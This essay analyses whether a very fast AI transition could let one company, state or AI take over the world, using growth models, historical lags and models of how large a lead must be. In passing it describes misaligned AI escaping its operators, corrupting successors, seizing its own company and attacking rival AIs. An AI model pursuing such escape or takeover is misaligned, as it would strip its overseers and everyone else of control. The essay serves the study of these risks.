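# Would a very fast AI transition lead to world takeover? The roles of concentrated knowledge, coordination and time

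## The claim and the terms it uses

People have designed every generation of AI so far, but many researchers now expect AI systems to do a growing share of that work, and some expect each generation to build the next one sooner than the last. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design an even better machine, he wrote, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on who would hold power after such an event, uses Good's description as its model of how the process starts.

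If the AI transition took only months, whoever led at the start might finish with AI so far beyond everyone else's that no government, company or alliance could resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Sceptics reply that power stayed divided after nearly every earlier invention and would stay divided after AI. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "taking over the world" can mean several things.

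### Singleton, takeover, decisive strategic advantage

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The definition doesn't specify what form the agency takes or how well it behaves. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that everyone ends up following because its followers favour one another. People inside a singleton can still pursue very different goals, as citizens of a liberal state do. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but this long-run forecast doesn't depend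 on a fast AI transition.

In a world takeover, one actor gains effective control over all the others without their free consent. A takeover is one way to reach a singleton, and a treaty is another. A conqueror who loses everything to a revolt a year later has taken over the world without founding a singleton, because a singleton must be able to put down revolts.

"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The term describes a capacity, and Grace's summary separates the question of whether a project gains it from whether the project then uses it to form a singleton. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that the advantage is relative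 to the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might be useless for that today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An actor able to destroy everyone, including itself, could threaten others but might have no means of governing them.

Some awkward cases show where the terms come apart.

In 1946, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. Commenters under Grace's summary disagree about whether this was a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that a few bombs, quickly replenished, could have won the world, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and industry. Either way, the United States didn't take over the world. It didn't become a singleton either, since it didn't govern the Soviet Union or stop it from building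 its own bomb by 1949.

A world body with enforcement powers is a singleton only if those powers are strong enough. The United Nations is not a singleton because it cannot disarm a great power. A body that could stop any member from building forbidden weapons, and that no member could overthrow, would probably qualify. Creating such a body would not be a world takeover if states founded it freely, but it would be if one state wrote the charter and forced the others to sign, regardless of the charter's wording.

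A company that produced most of the world's output would meet none of the three definitions unless it could also defend what it owned. Its data centres and factories would stand on the territory of states with police and armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, writing under Grace's summary, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize everyone else's without serious repercussions. Grace similarly points out that one AI program could do most of the world's valuable work without ruling anything, because its copies work for many different owners.

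The hardest case is an AI that could dominate the world but refrains. It has a decisive strategic advantage by assumption, but whether it is also a singleton depends on how it treats potential rivals. Bostrom allows for a superintelligent singleton that its inhabitants hardly ever notice because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as security. An AI that leaves people alone but would quietly sabotage any project able to challenge it fits that description. It has arguably also taken over, since nobody agreed to let it block rivals. If the AI instead lets others catch up, it is not a singleton, and it will lose its advantage.

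### What "very fast" means

A fast transition is one in which AI progress that would otherwise take years happens in months or less. An "intelligence explosion" is a fast transition caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. One lucky discovery might produce a fast transition without this feedback loop. AI could also speed up its own development but level off at twice the old pace, which would be much too slow to count as fast here.

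MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. This thought experiment speeds up technology in general, but AI software could improve ten times faster while drug trials, chip plants and shipyards run closer to their usual speed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven. A fast transition in AI therefore doesn't automatically mean a fast transition in weapons or industrial output, and much of the takeover argument depends on how far these lag behind AI.

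### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the mechanism. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip requires years of construction and manufacturing.

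They also estimate how big the workforce could get. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Models write about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that allow up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower. A frontier company now employs a few thousand people. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be wrong.

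Would such a workforce make progress accelerate, or would the problems get harder faster than the researchers multiply? Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add when they all work at once, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Whether progress slows down or speeds up therefore depends on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the "returns to research effort". Progress slows down if $r$ is below 1, keeps a steady pace if $r$ is exactly 1, and speeds up if $r$ is above 1.

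Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging over the subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency, the ninth takes about two weeks and all nine take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what is now a year of progress takes about five weeks.

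The time to a tenfold pace is sensitive to $r$, even within the central range. If $\beta$ stays at 1.01, the same calculation gives roughly two and a half years when $r$ is 1.2 and about nine months when $r$ is 1.9. These times are measured from full automation. On the central figures, outsiders would have more than a year between full automation and the tenfold pace, provided they knew that full automation had happened.

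The evidence for $r$ is not very good, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress fades. The data come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so some of the gains credited to software may be due to hardware, which would make the estimates too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including these could raise $r$. The number of published authors, used as a proxy for research labour, could bias the estimates in either direction. The equation also cannot hold forever, because for any $r$ above 1 it yields infinite progress in finite time. At some point $r$ has to drop below 1, and nobody knows how much progress would come before then.

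Diminishing returns are also only one of the frictions. The others don't appear in the equation at all:

- Research needs computing power for experiments. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody has settled whether they must.
- Models need data. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Coding and mathematics get around this because a model can check its own attempts, but biology may have to wait for the laboratory.
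- Some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Theoretical work suggests that sufficiently quick automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, though there is no good evidence on which tasks those would be.
- Training a frontier model can take three months or more. At a tenfold pace, three months is two and a half years of progress at today's speed. A developer would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or shorten its runs a great deal, to keep that up.

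The figure of a year and a half therefore depends on full automation, on $r$ staying at its central value and on none of these frictions slowing progress. It shows that a fast transition is consistent with what researchers know about AI progress, but not how likely one is.

### Where automation stands

By the autumn of 2026 AI systems did much of the day-to-day work of AI research under human direction. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures, which show that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13%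 to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied a lot with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

AI doing more of the work does not necessarily speed up progress. In September 2026, Naam could still make the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Some six weeks later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*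 reports a 1.9-times increase on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

There are reasons to discount this estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at around twelve times, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic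 redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

Even at face value, a doubled pace means two years of progress in one year, which is well short of a fast transition. The finding also doesn't measure $r$, because people still direct the research and $r$ describes what happens once they no longer need to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies a related threshold, "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI speeds up AI progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Drawing on that analysis, Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains had not yet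 reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

People disagree about how close such a transition is. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether $r$ is above 1 and whether frictions prevent it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment, which found no sign of a major bottleneck in the following twelve months. METR had no confidence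 in that conclusion.

### The argument in five premises

The case for takeover needs more than speed. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The transition is fast. AI goes from roughly today's abilities to far beyond human ones within months.
2. One actor, the leader, enters the transition ahead of the others and stays ahead.
3. The leader holds together, so that its people or AI systems carry out one plan.
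4. The leader can turn better AI into control over rivals who have money, laws and armies.
5. The others do not stop it in time.

If all five hold, one actor takes over the world.

The five premises are not independent, so multiplying separate guesses for each would give a misleading answer. A faster transition helps the leader stay ahead, because the same lag in months becomes a bigger gap in ability. It also leaves everyone else less time to notice and react, but the leader has less time too. Steps towards control that need factories, soldiers or gradually won allies may take as long as ever, and rivals could catch up before the leader can use its advantage outside its data centres.

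The claim that one actor stays ahead runs against the usual history of technology. Christiano, in a guest passage in Grace's post, notes that inventions normally spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the edge is enormous. Anyone who expects takeover therefore has to explain why AI would be different. One obvious explanation is the feedback loop, if the leader keeps its advances for its own use. *Paths to singleton* argues that the outcome depends on this condition, because AI progress that developers sell as they make it favours many powers, while progress that stays inside one project could favour a singleton.

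Why a lead would turn into control needs its own explanation, because strong actors today mostly trade with weaker ones instead of conquering them. The same essay gives two reasons. Conquest is expensive, and a rival's most valuable asset is often its people, whose skills a conqueror can't simply take. AI weakens the second reason, since an AI can copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as their former owner did, but fighting would still be expensive.

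The leader may be a group of people or an AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence and takeover by AI that has escaped control as separate dangers. The premises apply to both but require different things of each. A company or government faction has to keep its members loyal and its AI obedient, while an AI has to get its many copies to cooperate. The company that built the AI could be the first to lose to it. Chan and colleagues describe versions of both kinds of takeover: a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one, insiders with secret access to the best systems, and misaligned AI that corrupts its own successors or spreads beyond its operators' machines.

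If any of the five premises is false, takeover would not happen in this way. Power might stay divided, or a singleton might still form by agreement. Bostrom thought a catastrophe could lead states to make such an agreement, and noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

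## How large a lead has to be

Technology companies often have six-month leads over their competitors without taking over the world. Anyone who argues that such a lead could allow takeover therefore has to explain why it would give a much larger advantage during a fast AI transition. Bostrom gave one explanation in 2014. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave another in 2019 but later withdrew it after finding a mistake in how he had measured the lead.

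### Comparing the lag with the length of the transition

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to get from human level to far beyond the combined intelligence of humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, another post in the reading group on the book, explains that he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. A transition that packs years of progress into six months is only moderate on this scale.

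To find the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The gap between the two countries was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, four for satellites, one for human spaceflight, four for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. He doubts that such lags will disappear, even though knowledge now travels faster. One project will have better staff or hit on a better approach, and a rival may need months to change course even if it can see what the leader is doing.

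A takeoff of hours or days is shorter than all six of these lags, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If the takeoff lasted several decades, much longer than any of the lags, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would ever be overwhelmingly ahead. Bostrom thinks either outcome could easily happen in a moderate takeoff.

He gives an example of how a lead could be decisive even in the moderate case. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. Then comes the "crossover", when the AI's own work becomes the main source of progress, and the rest of the takeoff takes only three months. The leader therefore has a superintelligence in month 12, when its rival is still relying mainly on human researchers and is three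 months away from its own crossover in month 15.

The result depends on the shape of the curve. If progress ran at an even pace all year, a rival six months behind would be halfway through when the leader finished. On Bostrom's curve, the leader needs a lead longer than the final, explosive stretch. With a lead of only two months, the rival is already a month past the crossover when the leader finishes, and its own AI is improving itself. A lead much shorter than the whole takeoff can be enough, but only if most of the gain comes right at the end.

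The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the cyclist in front and spares those behind. He adds that a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter. Similarly, a project that falls far enough behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the technology to use them.

### Thirty industrial years in a few months

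Bostrom's reasoning suggests that a gradual transition would be fairly safe from takeover. Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with continuous growth spread over many projects. He then asked how large a lead over everyone else a country would have needed to conquer the world in the industrial era.

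His answer was a lead of about thirty years. He used the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He also pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best navies of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No great power ever got thirty years ahead of the others, so none could conquer the rest.

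Thirty years of progress would take three years at ten times the speed, and a bit under four months at a hundred times. Leads of that length are common among technology projects. Kokotajlo thought that a leading AI project could keep its discoveries to itself and rely on its investors' money for about five years, much as DeepMind had lost its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He also thought that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. He concluded that even a gradual transition had at least a 30% chance of giving one project or one AI the ability to take over the world.

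The historical half of this argument is weak. The Elo figures are guesses, as Kokotajlo more or less admits when he writes that he is no historian. A German army of 1939 would have needed the fuel, spare parts and trade of 1939, which the economy of 1910 couldn't have supplied for long. In his closing scenario, the leader's one-year advantage narrows to six months, which he miscounts as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the thirty years he says a conqueror would need.

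### Leads in ideas and leads in years

The more serious mistake is one that Kokotajlo found himself. He explained it in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage), where he noted that none of his many critics had caught it. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the runner-up lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the runner-up will take to reach the point where the leader stands now. The runner-up's pace connects them:

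$$\text{clock-time lead}=\frac{\text{idea lead}}{\text{runner-up's new ideas per year}}$$

Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas that the runner-up lacks. If the runner-up finds 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold and the runner-up finds 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. Its lead in years has shrunk by nine-tenths, even though none of its ideas have leaked.

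This undermines the 2019 argument because one half measured the lead in years at today's pace and the other in years at the faster pace. At 100 ideas a year, a thirty-year lead is 3,000 ideas. At ten times that pace, finding 3,000 ideas takes three years, which is why a three-year lead seemed sufficient. But a project that is three years ahead at today's pace is only 300 ideas ahead. It would have to extend that lead to 3,000 ideas while the whole world speeds up. Kokotajlo's review rates this as almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead over the course of the twentieth century.

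Whether the leader can manage this depends on where its new ideas come from. Kokotajlo pictures two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate down the on-ramp, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in clock time stays the same. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

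Some invented figures show how much the in-house share matters. The leader starts with 300 private ideas, and public research produces 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. Over the next three years, public research accelerates smoothly to 1,000 ideas a year, and it stays at that pace afterwards. The runner-up has nothing but the public ideas. At the end of the three years, the leader's position is as follows:

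| Share of the leader's new ideas made in-house | Idea lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430 | 5 months |
| 30% | 800 | 10 months |
| 50% | 1,470 | 18 months |
| 70% | 3,040 | 3 years |

The leader has to make about 70% of its new discoveries itself to stay three years ahead. If the same tenfold speed-up takes one year instead of three, the leader has to make about 87% itself, because it has less time to add to its private stock of knowledge. A faster transition therefore makes hoarding harder, as long as the acceleration reaches everyone.

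Kokotajlo still thought a single company could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. The table makes this look optimistic, since a leader with a constant 30% share ends up with only 800 of the 3,000 ideas it needs. But if AI does the research and the best AI runs only inside the leading company, that company's share would rise as its AI improved.

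Kokotajlo's retraction therefore weakens the case for takeover much more if everyone speeds up together than if an intelligence explosion happens inside one company. In the second case, the runner-up continues at roughly its old pace until its own AI can take over the research, and the leader can easily discover ten times as many ideas in the meantime. Kokotajlo accepted that, to the extent that progress is widely distributed, his corrected model pointed to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. He also thought that a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely with AI than in the past, because leaks and spying would lag behind the technology.

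### How a fixed lead becomes a growing gap

When the leader and the runner-up do follow the same accelerating path, speed works strongly in the leader's favour. A simple case is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Let $Y$ be the leader's output, which could mean economic output or the quality of its AI. Then

$$Y_{\text{leader}}(t)=\frac{C}{t^*-t}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $t^*$ is the blow-up point, the date at which the formula gives infinite output. The runner-up follows the same curve a time $T$ later, so its blow-up point is $t^*+T$:

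$$Y_{\text{runner-up}}(t)=\frac{C}{t^*+T-t}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{leader}}}{Y_{\text{runner-up}}}=\frac{t^*+T-t}{t^*-t}=1+\frac{T}{t^*-t}$$

The ratio is one plus the lead divided by the time left before the leader's blow-up point. For a lead of six months it develops like this:

| Time left before the leader's blow-up point | Leader's output as a multiple of the runner-up's |
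|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 3 |
| 1 month | 7 |
| 1 week | 27 |

The leader stays six months ahead of its rival throughout this table. With five years to go, it produces 10% more than the rival, and that lead would hardly worry anyone. With a month to go, it produces seven times as much, although the rival will reach the same output six months later.

The numbers depend on how sharply progress accelerates. In Chan and colleagues' central case, the leader has completed its nine doublings of software quality 17 months after full automation. A project six months behind on the same path has by then completed a little over three, so the leader's software is about 50 times as good. This assumes that the two projects have equal computing power and share nothing.

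*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about national economies, where accelerating growth would keep widening an initial lead. If one country is fourteen years ahead of another and output doubles every fourteen years, the leading country produces twice as much. Once output doubles every two years, the same fourteen years contain seven doublings, and the leading country produces 128 times as much. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that has published a model of AI adoption, compares the effect to the Tour de France. Two riders thirty seconds apart keep a constant distance on the flat, but the distance grows when the first one starts downhill, even if both pedal equally hard.

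As with Chan and colleagues' equation, growth has to fall below the curve before output becomes infinite, and the eventual value of a lead depends on the path growth takes from there.

If progress stops altogether at some limit, the leader gets there first and has a large advantage for a few months, then loses it as the runner-up catches up. Suppose progress stops with one month left on the leader's clock, when the ratio is 7. The ratio falls to 6 after one month and 4 after three, and the two are level after six.

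If progress continues at a steady exponential pace instead, the ratio settles at a constant value. A six-month lead gives the leader 64 times the follower's output for as long as output doubles every month, and this factor falls to about 1.4 if the doubling time lengthens to a year.

A leader whose advantage comes only from a burst of software progress therefore has roughly its original lead, measured in clock time, to use that advantage. Its rivals then catch up unless it has used the time to hold them back or to start something else that keeps growing, such as a large expansion of its chip supply or industry.

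### Which kind of lead gives power

A commenter under Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "janky". He hoped somebody would find data showing whether the lead in years that a conqueror needs had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year, but nobody in the discussion offered any.

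Both leads probably matter, at different stages. When one side's ships or software fight the other's, the outcome depends on how much better they are, and so on the ideas behind them, rather than on how long the rival would need to catch up. But preparing for the fight may take as long as ever, and meanwhile the runner-up gets closer to the leader's present position. A project can be 50 times ahead in software and still fail because it needed eight months to turn that lead into control and had only six.

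Counting ideas also treats them as interchangeable. Another commenter under the same review distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a tall one, which is an overwhelming advantage in a single very important capability. Different projects are likely to focus on different capabilities, so the project that leads overall may be behind in the one that decides a conflict.

Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, extends the idea of a tall advantage by arguing that an AI could become able to take over with only a small edge if that edge is in a field where attack is much easier than defence. His main example is biological warfare. A defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once, so how far AI can surpass human intelligence may matter less than which abilities it gets first.

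Sotala writes that the lead an AI needs would also depend on its goals. An AI that cared about living people would have to take control without killing many of them, which may require greater abilities than destruction does. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would have to be able to run power plants and rebuild afterwards, unless it expected to be destroyed soon and chose to gamble. This limits how small the edge he describes could be, because an AI that could defeat humanity but not keep its own computers running would have little reason to attack.

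At the other extreme, a commenter in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review suggested that an AI controlling resources worth more than half of the world's output could probably win by brute military force, without clever weapons or unusual powers of persuasion. The necessary lead would lie somewhere between Sotala's small edge and this upper limit, which is an enormous range.

### Time to attack and time to defend

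In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI will end up in charge or several will share power, a question they call the polarity problem. They measure leads entirely in clock time. The AIs they consider seek power for themselves, though much of the reasoning would also apply to rival governments.

The simplest version of their model has two AIs, a leader and a laggard. Each goes through a takeoff, and both takeoffs last equally long. The leader then needs some time to prepare an attack, which permanently disables any rival without a defence. The laggard needs time to prepare its defence, and it starts later because of its lag. One AI wins outright if

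$$t_{\text{attack}}<t_{\text{lag}}+t_{\text{defence}}$$

The length of the takeoff appears on both sides and cancels out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the length of the takeoff has no causal effect on whether one AI wins or several survive.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who compared the lead with the length of the takeoff. The disagreement comes mostly from the model's assumption that an AI can do nothing to defend itself until its takeoff is over. If a takeoff lasts ten years and the laggard is six months behind, the laggard already has most of the leader's abilities when the leader finishes, and it could have been preparing a defence for years. If the takeoff lasts eight months, the same laggard is only two months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Takeoff speed can also affect how long it takes to attack and to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that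 AIs which are already very advanced at the end of takeoff would need less time for both. If both times shrink to days while the lag stays at six months, the leader wins easily.

The formula does correct Bostrom's account by showing that a lead can be long compared with the takeoff and still fail, if the attack takes longer than the lead to prepare and the defence is quick. It also favours the attacker, since the laggard has to prepare its defence fast enough to make up for its late start. If the defence takes longer to prepare than the attack, the leader wins even with no lag.

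Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the model with someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. With the probabilities they assign to the possible orderings, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. In another example, where the average lag is 15 units of time, the attack takes 30 and the defence takes 3, the chance is about 0.3%. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates, so the results are not forecasts. But they show that two people who agree about the size of the lead may disagree about whether takeover will happen because they disagree about how long an attack would take.

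Later versions of the model let the AIs choose what to do. The leader usually attacks if it expects to win and would lose little by failing, because a laggard left alone might overtake it and attack later. According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a single winner is less likely when the AIs don't know who leads or when there are many rivals. An AI that doesn't know whether it leads has more reason to defend itself, since attacking second could leave it defenceless. A leader with many rivals has to split its resources and beat all of them in time. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the lead over the runner-up, how many others are close behind, and whether the leader knows it is ahead.

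### A company's lead and a state's lead

A leading AI company may be similar in size to its nearest rival, but it is tiny compared with the rest of the world, so Christiano thinks it would need an enormous edge. In Grace's post, he says a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He expects such a team to sell or lease its technology long before it reached that point, because a technology earns more when more people use it.

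A commenter on Grace's post objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole world, since outproducing a targeted part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano replied that the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold rise.

Christiano sees states differently from companies. Kokotajlo's review quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war with ease. He also expects this to take less and less time if progress accelerates. A state starts out much larger than a company, and it can pay for a secret project by taxing an economy that runs on public technology. A company that keeps its inventions secret gives up the income from selling them.

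Under the hyperbolic formula, starting size matters a great deal. Suppose a state would have a quarter of the world's output if every country had the same technology, and everyone else is six months behind on the same path. The state needs a ratio of 3 to equal the rest of the world combined, and it gets there three months before its blow-up point. A company that needs a ratio of 10,000 gets there about 26 minutes before. Even on the steeper curve from Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the company would get there only about five days before the blow-up point, and growth would very likely have levelled off by then.

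Christiano does describe an exception to this arithmetic, in which a small group's resources suddenly become much more important. In a comment under Grace's post, he writes that if AI research capacity went from a small part of the economy to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. This would have to happen fast and surprise the rest of the world, or others would buy up the same resources first. He thought it unlikely in 2014, and believed that clearer communication could make it even less likely. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage.

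Kokotajlo replies that a company doesn't need to fight a state. Small groups have often gained control of large ones, and he imagines a company taking over the United States government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, usually after the company's own AI has taken over the company. The relevant lead would then be over the people who guard one government, and comparing a company's output with the world's is a poor guide to how large that lead has to be.

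## How concentrated the key knowledge is

In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a leader that wants to stay far ahead has to make most of its new discoveries itself and keep them secret. How feasible this is depends on the kind of knowledge. A competitor can learn some kinds from a published paper, while others require years of practice or a very large computer.

### What a rival would need

Ideas about how to build and train AI are the most widely held part of the key knowledge. Developers across the field use the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and many later improvements are also widely known. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They estimate that shared technical progress cut the computing power needed for a given test score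 by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Only one or a few companies know the newest ideas, but competitors often reach similar results soon afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the computing power, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

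The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and they contain the results of all the other work. One company usually holds the weights of a closed model. A rival that trains its own model ends up with different weights that give it similar abilities, but the training takes a great deal of computing power and often several months. A copy of the original weights works immediately, even for someone who couldn't have produced them. If the copied model can do AI research, its new owner can also use it to do the research for the next model, which an ordinary model would help with very little.

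Engineers also know many things that nobody has written down, such as how to keep a long training run from failing. At each leading company, a few thousand people each have only part of this know-how. Even these companies don't seem to have mastered it. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for the developer, release period and computing power, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap is due to specialisation, but it also suggests that companies can't reliably repeat their own best results.

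Finally, models learn from data and from training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic grading. Any large developer can collect public web text. Environments are often private, but a competitor with money and good engineers can build its own. Records of how a company's staff do research are harder to replace. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and give this as one reason why AI may take over AI research before most other work.

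### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could outpace everyone else, in blog posts later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

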